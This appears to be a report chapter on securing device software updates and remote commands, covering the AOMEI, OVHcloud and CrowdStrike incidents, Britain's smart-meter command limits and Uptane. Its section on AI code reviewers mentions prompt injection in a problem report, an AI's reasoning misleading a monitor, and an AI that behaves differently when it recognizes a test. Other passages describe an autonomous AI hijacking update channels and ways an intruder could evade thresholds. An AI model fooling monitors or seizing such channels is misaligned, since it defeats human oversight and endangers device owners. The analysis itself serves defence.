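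Few owners are likely to check their phone's software manually, but a few may be enough to catch a mass attack. If one owner in 10,000 checks, a harmful version sent to a million phones would reach about 100 people who check. A version sent to ten phones would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of reaching one of them. Manual checks therefore discourage attacks on a whole fleet more than attacks on selected people. They also reveal a harmful version only after the phone has installed it.

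### AOMEI's update files

AOMEI, a company registered in Hong Kong, makes a backup program for Windows that regularly contacts the company's servers. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on those servers so that the program would download malware. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) reports that each alteration lasted only five to ten minutes before the genuine files returned. Google had never seen a supply-chain compromise with such short periods of exposure.

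*Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that investigators confirmed three periods of tampering, on May 28, July 16 and July 20, which together lasted 21 minutes. Google identified affected organizations in 11 countries but did not say how many there were in total, and it thinks there were probably other periods it could not observe.

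ManageEngine, an outside company, noticed the attack first. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026) reports that on May 28 ManageEngine's security software recorded the backup program installing a remote-administration tool on a customer's computer, and that the same thing happened to an unrelated customer in another country. ManageEngine says it warned AOMEI in June, but the attackers struck at least twice more.

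AOMEI found traces of the intrusion only after ManageEngine told it the exact time of one of the July alterations, according to Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*. The company then updated the server and has found no malicious files since. Updating the server did not clean the computers already infected, and by October 20 AOMEI had not notified their owners.

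Anyone who inspected the server at almost any other time would have found only genuine files. A check on the customer's computer catches this kind of attack more reliably because it runs whenever a file arrives. If the program had accepted only files listed in a public log, the attackers would have had to add their files to the log, and those entries would have remained after they restored the server.

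### OVHcloud's replaced releases

On October 19, 2026, an attacker with access to a developer's GitHub account replaced the finished files in five releases of a command-line tool that customers of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, use to manage their services. The replacements contained malware for stealing passwords and other secrets. Markovic (2026) writes in *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* that they were available from 2:47 p.m. to 4:21 p.m. OVHcloud blocked them after a customer reported the problem. The company has released few figures, and it is unclear how many people downloaded the files.

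The attacker did not touch the source code or the build system, so customers who built the tool from source were safe. Le Fil IA's *Le client en ligne de commande d'OVHcloud compromis par un pirate* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the French site Next, says the customer became suspicious when an automated check of a file's digest failed. If that is right, this customer's routine check protected everyone who would have downloaded the tool later that day.

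In *OVHCloud repository hacked*, Targett (2026) reports that the customer suggested OVHcloud make published releases unchangeable. OVHcloud has now turned on an existing GitHub setting that does this.

### Checks that most software skips

Many programs would not have made the check that OVHcloud's customer did. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 package managers, the programs that download software components for developers. Ryan simulated an intruder who controlled the registry but not the signing keys, and observed whether each package manager would run altered packages under its default settings.

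Only two of the 25 package managers verified every package. Nine more did so if the developer had kept a list of digests from an earlier download. Such a list protects an existing project from later changes, but not a new project that first downloads a package after an intruder has altered it. Only Go's package manager checked signatures by default.

Publishers have adopted signing faster than users have started checking signatures. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security, counts more than 270,000 files on PyPI with signed statements about their origin. Those statements protect a car or inverter maker only if its build system checks them before using the files.

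### Why car and meter firmware is harder to check

Outsiders can rebuild Debian because its source code is public. Makers of cars and meters usually keep their source code secret, to protect their designs or because their contracts with suppliers require it. A carmaker may not even have all the source code, since a supplier can deliver the firmware for a brake computer as a compiled file. Rebuilding old firmware may also require a compiler that nobody sells any more.

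An outsider who has the source code would still need to know what a particular device is running. A Pixel can report a digest of its system software to a connected computer, but a sealed electricity meter may offer its owner no such function. If the firmware alone determines what a device reports, altered firmware could report the digest of the genuine version.

Makers can still do some of this checking without publishing their code. They can build each release in several separate environments, as SolarWinds now does, or let a testing laboratory rebuild it under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory would be a stronger check, because an intruder in the maker's network would not automatically have access to the laboratory's systems.

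Makers can also publish digests. The Pixel log contains only a version identifier and a digest for each system image, and Google encourages other makers to create their own logs. Under Uptane's design, the list of approved files is the same for every car, so it would suit a public log well. The separate lists for individual cars would be more awkward to publish, because they could reveal what each car contains and when it was updated.

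### Whether an AI reviewer is independent

Rebuilding can confirm that a file matches its source, but someone still has to judge whether the source is safe. No maker could carry out an investigation as large as FireEye's for every update, but AI could make the work much faster. Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, credits the company's AI package reviewer with detecting the TanStack attack. StepSecurity is describing its own product, and one success does not show how many harmful packages the reviewer misses.

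A second reviewer helps only if it catches harmful changes that the first one misses. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful changes. If a second reviewer also misses 10 percent, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only 1 percent of harmful changes will get past both. But if the second is a copy of the same model and misses 80 percent of what the first missed, 8 percent will get past both, so the second review adds little.

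An attacker can also put instructions for the AI in the code it reviews, as one did in a problem report at Cline. Copies of one model are likely to fall for the same trick. Another AI's explanation of the code can mislead a reviewer too, as Claude's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors about the PyPI attack.

Using a different company's model as the second reviewer should help, although AI companies train their models on much of the same public text. It will not help much if one administrator's account can change both reviewers' instructions, or if the AI that wrote the update also chooses which files the reviewer receives. People can also miss the same problem, as when SolarWinds and two outside companies could not explain an early customer report.

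A maker can estimate how independent its reviewers are by planting known flaws in test copies of its software and counting how many all the reviewers miss. The result would apply only to the kinds of flaw the testers thought of, and an AI that recognized the test might behave differently in real work. Until makers have this evidence, they would be wise to treat several copies of one model as a single reviewer, and to require approval from a person who has examined the change without relying on the AI's summary.

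Comparing digests requires no judgement, so an ordinary program can do it. Instructions hidden in the source code cannot make that program treat two different digests as the same.

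## Staged release and limits on the number of commands

A maker that has rebuilt an update from source can be confident that the file matches what its developers wrote, but it may still not know how the update will behave on a million devices. Many makers find out through staged release, in which they send the update to a small share of the fleet, wait, and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, most devices still have the old version. Engineers sometimes call the extent of the damage the "blast radius", a term used in Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, which describes how the company changes its cloud service.

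Remote commands act at once, so they need a different safeguard. A command limit caps how many commands of one kind a system will pass on in a given time. Like staged release, it gives people a chance to notice a problem before it reaches the whole fleet.

### The chance of noticing a fault

Let *p* be the chance that any one device shows a fault during the first stage and that a report of it reaches the maker. The chance that this device produces no report is 1 − *p*. If *n* devices receive the update and their faults are independent, the chance that none of them produces a report is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one report is therefore

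1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a thermostat company sends a new version to 10,000 homes and the chance of a fault appearing in each home, *p*, is 0.001, the chance that it appears in at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 percent. The next table shows how quickly this chance falls when the fault is rarer or the first stage is smaller.

| Chance that one device shows and reports the fault | 100 devices | 1,000 devices | 10,000 devices |
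|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of at least one report takes about 3/*p* devices, which is 3,000 when *p* is 0.001.

The company may receive reports of a fault without connecting them to the update. With *p* at 0.001, it can expect about ten reports from its 10,000 homes. If those homes normally make 100 complaints in the same period, that number will often rise or fall by ten through chance alone. The company is more likely to notice the fault if it looks for an unusual kind of complaint, or compares these homes with 10,000 similar ones that still have the old version.

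The first stage also has to resemble the rest of the fleet. If the company tries the update only on its employees' thermostats, and those are all the latest model, it won't find faults that affect only older models. The trial also has to last long enough for faults to appear. Nest's faulty firmware of December 2015 took about two weeks to show its effects, so a one-week trial would probably have found nothing.

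If nothing visible happens during the trial, *p* is zero and a larger first stage does not help. SolarWinds' altered updates came close to this, which helps explain why they went undetected for about nine months. An intruder or an autonomous AI that can wait could send an update that behaves normally until the whole fleet has installed it. Staged release therefore protects mainly against mistakes and impatient attackers, and a maker still needs to check the source code and the build.

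### The CrowdStrike file that skipped the stages

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike already staged new versions of Falcon's code, sending them first to its own employees, then to customers who had volunteered, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent customers small files of rules for detecting suspicious behaviour, and it did not stage these. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the files as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

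CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 such files a day to keep up with new attacks, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, later told a US House committee that the company had not given these files the same quality checks as code either.

The fault began with a version of Falcon released in February 2024, which introduced a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 pieces of information for a rule to examine, but Falcon supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch stayed hidden for almost five months because the rules CrowdStrike used in testing, and the first ones it sent to customers, accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never read it.

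At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released two more rules for its Falcon security software, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. A checking program approved the file because it was written as if Falcon would supply all 21 inputs. Falcon supplied only 20, so on customers' computers it tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is more than 100,000 a minute on average, but less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The harm was disproportionate because many of Falcon's customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call centres had trouble working,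 according to PYMNTS's *Trending*. Channel Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. People had to repair many of those by hand. On July 29, CrowdStrike counted about 99 percent of its usual number of Windows computers online.

Staged release would have been unusually good at catching this fault, because the file crashed the computers so reliably. Even if only half of the affected computers had revealed the problem, a first stage of ten computers would have had a 99.9 percent chance of exposing it. But a crashed computer cannot report the crash, so CrowdStrike would have had to treat a sudden loss of contact as a warning.

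The company had relied instead on its checking program and on the success of earlier rules of the same type. Those successes were weak evidence because none of the earlier rules had used the 21st item. The incident also shows the danger of exempting settings files from staging when they can change how a device behaves.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of items and stopped Falcon from reading past the end of its data. It also now sends each new rule to a small group of computers first and then to successively larger groups, waiting at each step to collect measurements. Meyers called this a "system of concentric rings", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

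By July 2025, customers could also set different update schedules for test computers, ordinary workstations and critical equipment, or keep a computer on a particular version of the rules, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025).

The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) describes the customers who go first as "essentially serving as guinea pigs", and a hospital has good reason to let others take that risk. If most customers choose to wait, the first stage will be small and contain few of the computers whose failure would matter most. CrowdStrike can reduce this problem by testing many combinations of hardware and software itself, which it says it now does.

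Microsoft used its control over Windows to change how other security companies work. According to Channel Dive, Microsoft said after the outage that it would require them to release updates gradually. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that since April 1, 2025, antivirus companies have had to meet new requirements to keep the right to sign Windows drivers, the programs that run in the kernel.

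Microsoft also gave security products a way to run outside the kernel, where a fault should stop the product but not Windows. This system became generally available on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* lists Falcon among the products due to adopt it in early 2027, but CrowdStrike says the system will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so part of Falcon will apparently stay in the kernel.

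Security companies have technical reasons to be reluctant to move their software out of the kernel. A program in the kernel can stop a malicious process before it does anything, while a program outside may detect the process too late and is easier for malware to interfere with. More than two years after the outage, a bad rule is therefore less likely to crash a computer but still could, and CrowdStrike still depends on staging to keep such a crash from spreading.

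### Who enforces the stages

A release schedule stored on the maker's server can limit the damage from an honest mistake, but an intruder who controls the server can change the schedule so that the first stage includes the entire fleet. CrowdStrike's staged releases appear to have this weakness, because the system that creates and distributes its rules runs in the company's own cloud. Customers choose their schedules through the same platform, so it is unclear whether an intruder there could override those choices.

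Companies that don't meet Microsoft's requirement risk losing their signing rights, which gives them a strong reason to build good release procedures. The security company WatchGuard, for example, wrote *Microsoft AMDR* to show that its release practices comply. But the threat of losing signing rights would not stop an intruder from immediately sending one file to every customer.

An organization can add its own stages by deciding when its computers receive an update. Microsoft lets customers do this with its Defender security software, whose updates it also releases gradually. The delay protects better if the organization's own systems enforce it, because an intruder at the supplier would then have to break into those systems too.

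Devices can also enforce stages themselves. Each thermostat could hash its serial number together with the new version number to get a number from 0 to 99. Those with 0 would install the update on the day it appeared in a public log, those with 1 to 9 would wait three days, and the rest would wait a week. An intruder on the maker's server could not shorten these delays, and different homes would go first with each version.

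This design needs a trustworthy clock, a way for the maker to stop a bad release (such as a signed withdrawal notice), and an exception for emergencies. If the server alone could declare an emergency, an intruder on the server would declare one to skip the wait. Skipping the wait should therefore require separate offline keys, as Uptane recommends for the root role.

### How Britain limits commands to electricity meters

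A single electricity meter cannot detect a flood of commands sent to many meters, because it receives only its own. NCSC's *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021), a set of requirements from Britain's cybersecurity agency, expects each meter to reject messages that someone has altered or resent. A properly signed disconnection command passes these checks whether the supplier sent one that day or 100,000, so someone has to count the commands centrally.

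In Britain, the DCC, which carries messages between energy suppliers and meters, limits the number of commands under an industry rulebook called the Smart Energy Code. The Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* requires each supplier to send the DCC a signed list of thresholds. For each kind of command, the list gives the maximum number the DCC should let through and the period it covers, from one minute to 30 days. A supplier can add a lower warning threshold, which triggers a notice without stopping any commands. The DCC also sets its own thresholds.

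The rules are strictest for critical commands, which need the supplier's own signature before a meter will act on them. If a supplier's list omits a critical command, the DCC sets that command's threshold to zero per 24 hours, so a forgotten entry blocks the command instead of leaving it unlimited. The same default applies to a supplier that has never sent a valid list.

When a command arrives, the DCC counts how many of that kind the supplier has sent during the period, including the new one, and compares the total with the threshold. If the total is too high, the DCC quarantines the command and alerts the supplier. According to the Smart Energy Code Company's *Service Request Processing Document*, the DCC may add its own cryptographic code only after a command has passed this check or the supplier has released it from quarantine. The meter requires that code, so an intruder at the supplier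 can't avoid the check by sending commands to the meter through another route.

Quarantined commands remain available to the supplier for 120 hours. To release them, the supplier must return a file that marks each one "Release" or "Delete" and is signed with a private key issued to an authorized member of its staff. The DCC then has 24 hours to check the file and carry out the instructions. After 120 hours, the DCC archives the commands, then permanently deletes them 30 days later.

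If the commands exceed one of the DCC's own thresholds, the DCC investigates first. It can tell the supplier to delete them, and the supplier has to follow that advice in its file.

### A worked example of a command limit

A supplier with two million electricity meters might disconnect up to 200 homes on a busy day, for instance because they are empty, and set a threshold of 300 disconnections per 1,440 minutes (24 hours). If the supplier has already sent 200 disconnection commands in that period, and an intruder who can sign commands as the supplier sends 50,000 more, the DCC passes the first 100 and quarantines the other 49,900.

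The intruder could try to go unnoticed by sending 100 disconnection commands a day, using the part of the limit that the supplier doesn't need. That would cut off 3,000 homes in a month if nobody reacted, but people whose electricity goes off for no apparent reason usually call their supplier the same day. The limit slows a mass disconnection enough to give staff time to investigate.

If the supplier had chosen a threshold of 60,000 because it was tired of interruptions, all 50,000 commands would pass its limit. But if the DCC had set its own threshold at 1,000, it would still stop everything after the first 800. The DCC's threshold is useful because the supplier's carelessness does not affect it.

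### How an intruder might get past the limit

Someone who controls a supplier's systems could ask the DCC to raise the threshold before sending any commands. The DCC must process a new list within 72 hours, or within 24 if it accepts the supplier's reason for urgency. Both limits are maximums, so they do not guarantee a delay.

If the new figures do not fit the DCC's guidance, the DCC phones a senior officer at the supplier, using contact details it already holds. This call is the better protection, because an AI that had stolen the supplier's keys and could imitate the officer's voice would still have to answer the call in the officer's place. But the DCC applies any figures the officer confirms, even if they are far too high. A busy officer could approve an intruder's request by assuming that a colleague had a good reason for it.

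An intruder with the key for releasing quarantined commands could also release the 49,900 commands in the example, unless the DCC's own threshold had stopped them. A supplier therefore loses much of the protection if it keeps that key on the same system as the key that signs disconnections.

Changing the keys that a meter trusts could be even more serious. Meters need new keys whenever a household switches supplier, and in the British system a separate party authorizes the change. That party keeps its own count of each supplier's requests and stops processing them once they exceed a daily limit that the supplier has set. If the limit is low, an intruder would have to get it raised before changing the keys on many meters in one day.

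The limits work differently for firmware, because the rules do not require the DCC to count requests that deliver new firmware to meters. But the DCC can count the separate signed commands that activate it. A threshold of 10,000 activations a day would amount to a staged release that neither the meter's maker nor an intruder on the supplier's server could speed up alone. For the communications hubs that connect meters to its network, the DCC must give suppliers at least seven days' notice before activating new firmware, unless there is an urgent security reason.

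### What delays and limits cost

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage a bad one can do, but it also delays security repairs. In November 2026, Microsoft's monthly security release covered 1,252 flaws, according to CrowdStrike, including 68 rated critical and one zero-day, a flaw that becomes known before a repair is available. If a maker spends a week testing a repair on 1 percent of its fleet, the other 99 percent stay vulnerable for that week. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw is.

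The right length for a stage depends on how soon a fault would show and how soon attackers are likely to strike. CrowdStrike's bad file caused crashes quickly, so stages of an hour or two would have prevented most of the damage while delaying protection very little. Catching a fault like Nest's would take stages of weeks. That delay may be acceptable for an update that adds a new display, but not for one that fixes a flaw criminals are already using.

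Staff also notice the delays more than the benefits. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 files a day, or roughly 4,000 a year, and nearly all would have been harmless without staging. Staff who wait through hundreds of uneventful stages may start to skip them. An intruder would have reason to label a harmful update urgent, so skipping a stage should require more approval than an ordinary release, even though this slows the response to real emergencies.

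Command limits also create work. The Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017) records complaints about the original British design, in which the DCC told suppliers about quarantined commands only by email. A supplier that missed the email might keep sending the blocked commands and overload the network. Someone with the right clearance also had to be available outside office hours to review the quarantined commands. Scottish Power, a supplier, proposed automatic alerts, which the DCC expected to cost about £980,000. The current procedures include such alerts, but a person still has to decide which commands to release. Avoiding this work is one reason a supplier might set its thresholds too high.

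The organization that runs a limit also becomes a control point. An intruder at the DCC could delay genuine commands, including those that restore power, or stop counting commands. The damage would be bounded because the DCC cannot sign a disconnection command for a supplier. The system fails badly only if intruders control both the DCC and the supplier, or if one of them is dishonest and the other is careless.

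Microsoft now sets release rules for companies whose products compete with its own, which raises a similar concern. David Weston, its corporate vice president of enterprise and operating-system security, acknowledges the competition in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* and presents Microsoft as a caretaker of everything that runs on Windows. As more security products come to rely on Microsoft's replacement for kernel access, a fault in it could affect several of them at once.

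## Spreading control among makers, operators and owners

Staged releases and command limits slow down whoever controls an update channel, but they usually leave one party in control. Decentralization goes further by dividing authority over devices so that no single party can change all of them. Some systems called decentralized divide only the work of delivering files, and these offer much less protection.

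Suppose the thermostat company copies its update files to a thousand servers. Updates can still be delivered if one server fails, but the company keeps sole authority over what every thermostat installs. If each thermostat also needed the approval of the household's energy supplier, an intruder at the company could no longer act alone. And if ten companies with unrelated systems each sold a tenth of the thermostats, an intruder at one company could reach only a tenth of them.

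### Many servers with one approver

In *ScalOTA*, Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo (2023) propose delivering car updates through electric charging stations. A Japanese carmaker's customers had complained about the cost of downloading updates over the mobile network. Downloads are also slow, because a car may be connected for only an hour a day, and fewer than 20 cars updating at once can use up the capacity of a mobile cell. Each station would keep copies of updates for the models common in its area and send them through a cable while the car charges. In tests on an emulated network, this cut the time for a 100-megabyte update by as much as 80%.

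The carmaker still approves every update. A supplier signs new software for the part it makes and sends a description of the software to the carmaker's director, the server that selects updates for each car. The director checks the description, adds any other updates the new software needs, and signs the bundle. The car gets this signed bundle from the carmaker, not the station, and uses the digests in it to check the files the station provides. An intruder at a station could therefore withhold an update but not alter it, and the car could still download the genuine files over the mobile network.

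Shoker and colleagues write that the update server would no longer be a "single point of attack or failure". That is true of downloads, which could continue if a server failed. For security, however, they assume that no attacker controls both the director and the store of approved software at the same time. An attacker who controlled both could approve harmful software for the whole fleet, and the stations would deliver it faster.

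### Approval by the fleet's operator

By default, Uptane lets only the carmaker decide which updates each car installs. It also describes two ways to give a say to an organization with many vehicles, such as a rental company or an army.

An organization such as a rental company can replace the carmaker's director, the server that selects updates for each car, with its own. A computer in the car that performs full verification then installs a file only if the carmaker has approved it and the organization has selected it. An intruder at the rental company could misuse only files the carmaker has approved. Alternatively, the car can require both the carmaker's director and the organization's director to agree. This protects against an intruder at either organization, but a disagreement or a broken server can block an urgent repair. Computers that perform partial verification have to trust one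 director or the other.

British electricity meters already require operator approval, since new firmware stays inactive until the energy supplier sends a signed command. Yutong says it seeks bus operators' approval for updates, but this is weaker protection unless the bus itself checks for that approval.

An operator may not be able to judge what it approves. An energy supplier, for example, usually receives a compiled file and must largely trust the maker's description of it. It can still test the update on a few of its own meters and question any update that nobody announced. If it approves everything automatically, its signature adds little protection beyond giving an intruder another key to steal.

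### When another party adds a way in

A harmful update is harder to send if a second party must approve it, but easier if that party can send updates alone, because an intruder can then choose which of the two to attack.

Uptane raises this problem in a discussion of government updates. An agency might want to send new traffic rules to cars that cross a border, or reroute them around a flood. If the agency could also override a car's functions, someone would have to decide whether one central server should issue the commands for every make of car, and whether drivers could pull over first. Uptane does not propose an answer. A central server would be a new control point, like the shutdown switches that players suggested in RAND's exercise.

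### The right to refuse or postpone

Owners already have some say over updates. Many phones and some cars ask before installing one, and CrowdStrike lets customers keep a computer on an older version of its rules. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with a network connection, will require makers of products that install security updates automatically to give users an easy way to turn this off and let them postpone an update.

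A right to refuse protects the owner only if the device enforces it. In one of Uptane's designs, the carmaker's server, called the director, proposes a set of updates, and a mechanic or owner can propose a different set, back and forth until both sides agree. But the director also runs this negotiation and signs the result, so an intruder who controlled it could probably skip the negotiation.

Most owners can't tell a harmful update from a useful one. Refusing every update protects them from the harmful ones but leaves them with every flaw the maker has already found. Postponing an update for a few days is usually a better compromise, since other people may discover a fault in that time.

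### Keys that owners hold

The strongest right an owner can have is to decide whose signatures the device accepts. The owner of a Google Pixel phone, for example, can unlock it, install an operating system signed with a different key, and lock it again so that it checks for that key from then on. Unlocking erases the owner's data, which makes the feature less useful to a thief.

Few people write their own operating system, so an owner who leaves Google's update channel usually joins another, such as the one for GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android. The owner still depends on a control point, but if many owners chose different systems, a compromise of Google's signing key would affect fewer phones.

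Uptane describes how a car's owner could replace the list of trusted keys and receive updates from a different source. The carmaker can prevent this by keeping the list in a protected chip. It has good reason to be cautious, because an owner who installed faulty brake software could injure other people. An intruder could also misuse the ability to replace the keys, so replacing them should at least require physical access to the car.

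### Offline controls and physical limits

A control that works without a network, such as the dial on Google's oldest Nest thermostats, protects an owner when the maker's servers fail or the maker ends its service. The dial is less useful against a harmful update, because the thermostat relies on firmware to read the dial, and the updated firmware could ignore it.

A switch that works without the firmware is better. Solar installations commonly have one, a manual isolator that disconnects the inverter. It stops a dangerous inverter but can't make a disabled one produce electricity. Someone also has to be on site to turn it, which is easy at home but slow across hundreds of unstaffed sites.

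Physical limits work without anyone present. Many electric water heaters have a separate cut-out that disconnects the power if the water gets too hot. An update can change the target temperature but cannot rewire the cut-out, so the cut-out works equally well against a programmer's mistake, a human intruder and an autonomous AI. But it restricts only one heater. If someone turned on thousands of heaters at once, they could disturb the power grid even if each stayed within its limit.

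### How much ten makers help

If ten makers have equal shares of a market and nothing in common, compromising one of them affects at most a tenth of the devices. But there are now ten makers that could lose control, so diversity does not necessarily reduce the total harm to a tenth.

Suppose each maker has a 2 percent chance of losing control of its channel in a given year, and the losses are independent. Nobody has measured the real figure. If one maker supplies every device, there is a 2 percent chance that an intruder reaches them all. With ten makers, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. Incidents become more common but smaller, and the average share of devices affected in a year is still 2 percent.

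Diversity helps most against very large losses. With ten makers, intruders can reach half the devices only if at least five makers lose control in the same year. The chance of exactly five doing so is 252 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five of the ten makers. This is less than one in a million, and including six or more hardly changes it.

The next table compares this with two less favourable cases. In one, smaller makers have weaker security, and each has a 4 percent chance of losing control. In the other, six of the ten makers use the same supplier, which can update all their devices and has its own 2 percent chance of losing control.

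| Market | Average share of devices affected | Chance of any incident | Chance that half or more are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maker, 2% risk | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten makers, 2% risk each | 2% | 18% | Less than 1 in a million |
| Ten makers, 4% risk each | 4% | 34% | About 1 in 46,000 |
| Ten makers, 2% risk each, six sharing a supplier | 3.2% | 20% | 2% |

Weaker security at small makers doubles the average loss, but a very large loss remains unlikely. The shared supplier adds little to the average loss but makes a very large loss about as likely as it was with a single maker.

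Diversity is therefore most valuable where harm grows faster than the number of affected devices, as it does once a grid loses more inverter capacity than its operator's reserves can replace. The case for diversity is weaker for phones, because much of the harm falls on each owner separately.

### What separate makers have in common

The shared-supplier case is realistic. Shoker and colleagues observe that a handful of well-known suppliers make most car parts across brands, and that the same communication units appear in dozens of models from different carmakers. They also mention a company that sends updates directly to cars for three carmakers. They use this overlap in their own proposal, where a charging station needs only one copy of an update that several brands share.

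Makers can also share a cloud company or a software library. If ten makers rent servers from the same cloud company, an intruder there might reach all ten build systems. A harmful library could get into all ten makers' updates, and each maker would then sign its own. A buyer who wants real diversity therefore has to find out who can change each device, which is harder than checking the brand.

Some markets have few brands. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, dominate the inverter market in Europe and worldwide, according to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). The IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) puts about 80 percent of the world's capacity to make inverters for solar panels and batteries in China.

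There is less evidence on whether small makers are easier to compromise. AOMEI, a backup-software company, apparently responded slowly to a warning, which fits the idea, but SolarWinds and Viasat had far more resources and also lost control.

### Laws that require makers to provide updates

Some laws require makers to keep a working update system. The Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027, when makers will have to repair security flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The Act doesn't always require over-the-air updates, but there may be no practical alternative for a product in millions of homes.

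Cars fall under separate rules in UN Regulation 156, which was adopted in 2020 and has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. A carmaker whose vehicles accept software updates must have an approved system for managing the updates and must protect them from tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. The United States does not apply this regulation.

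Both laws hold the maker responsible. They don't stop the maker from sharing approval with an operator, but they give it little reason to, because it may still have to answer for a repair that someone else delayed.

### The American limits on foreign software in cars

Other laws restrict who may control an update channel. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on cars with links to China or Russia. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* explains that companies from these countries "may be compelled to share data or allow remote access".

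The rule covers the hardware and software a car uses to communicate with the outside, and software that drives it without a human. According to BIS, the software ban takes effect with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Companies with close enough links to China or Russia also cannot sell new connected cars from model year 2027, even ones they build in the United States. The rule does not apply to cars already on the road or to vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, as BIS notes, so it would not cover a full-size bus like the Yutong that Ruter tested.

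Carmakers must certify that they have checked where their software comes from, and must report any material change within 60 days of discovering it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). BIS has issued three general exceptions, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*, and companies can apply for their own.

Ford has applied for a license so that it can keep selling the Lincoln Nautilus in the United States. It develops the car's software there but builds the car and installs the software in China. *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Reuters report that called the licensing process "complex and opaque". *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) covered Ford's application on December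 1. The company was likely to begin importing the 2027 model in January.

Congress may go further. Vimal (2026), in *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, reports that lawmakers from both parties have agreed on a bill to phase in a ban on vehicles and connected technology tied to China and other foreign adversaries, starting in January 2027. The bill was not yet law as of early December. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, reported in July that proposed limits on Chinese ownership could affect even carmakers based outside China.

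These rules are a reasonable response to the danger that a foreign government will force a maker to misuse its access. They do much less about an autonomous AI, because they change who holds the channel without reducing the power it gives, and an AI could take over an American carmaker's channel just as well as a Chinese one.

### Europe's restrictions and the objections to them

The EU has started by banning high-risk inverters from projects it funds. Advanced projects have until November 1 to seek approval under the old rules, according to Pandiello (2026) in *EU ban on Chinese inverters driven by cybersecurity, dependency risks*. A European Commission official said the Commission had evidence that inverters from high-risk countries could be used to disrupt the grid. But DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. Inverters already in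 use can stay, and national governments can still buy Chinese ones with their own money.

Buying inverters from companies based outside the high-risk countries would be fairly cheap for large solar plants. The IEA estimates that it adds just under 2 percent to the cost of a whole plant. For a small installation, it adds 3 to 4 percent with string inverters, the common type, but about 20 percent with some other types.

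A revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026, would affect far more equipment. It would remove high-risk suppliers from critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *EU unveils new plans to tackle Huawei, ZTE as China alleges protectionism*. The proposal covers 18 sectors, including energy and transport. The Commission suggested a deadline of three years, Spain wanted four, and the European Parliament favoured two, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026).

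The proposal would also have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* that national governments have dropped that part because they feared economic retaliation from China. They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticized the change, while a Chinese business group in Brussels welcomed it. The revision was still under negotiation in early December.

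China mainly objects that the draft judges suppliers by "non-technical risks", which its commerce ministry calls subjective and arbitrary, according to Xinhua's *China voices grave concern over draft revision of EU Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Reuters' *China to take countermeasures against EU if cybersecurity act revision is approved* (2026) reports that the ministry has threatened countermeasures if the EU passes a version that China considers a breach of world trade rules. China has an obvious commercial interest, but its objection has some force, because a supplier can fix a flaw in its product but can't change its home country's laws.

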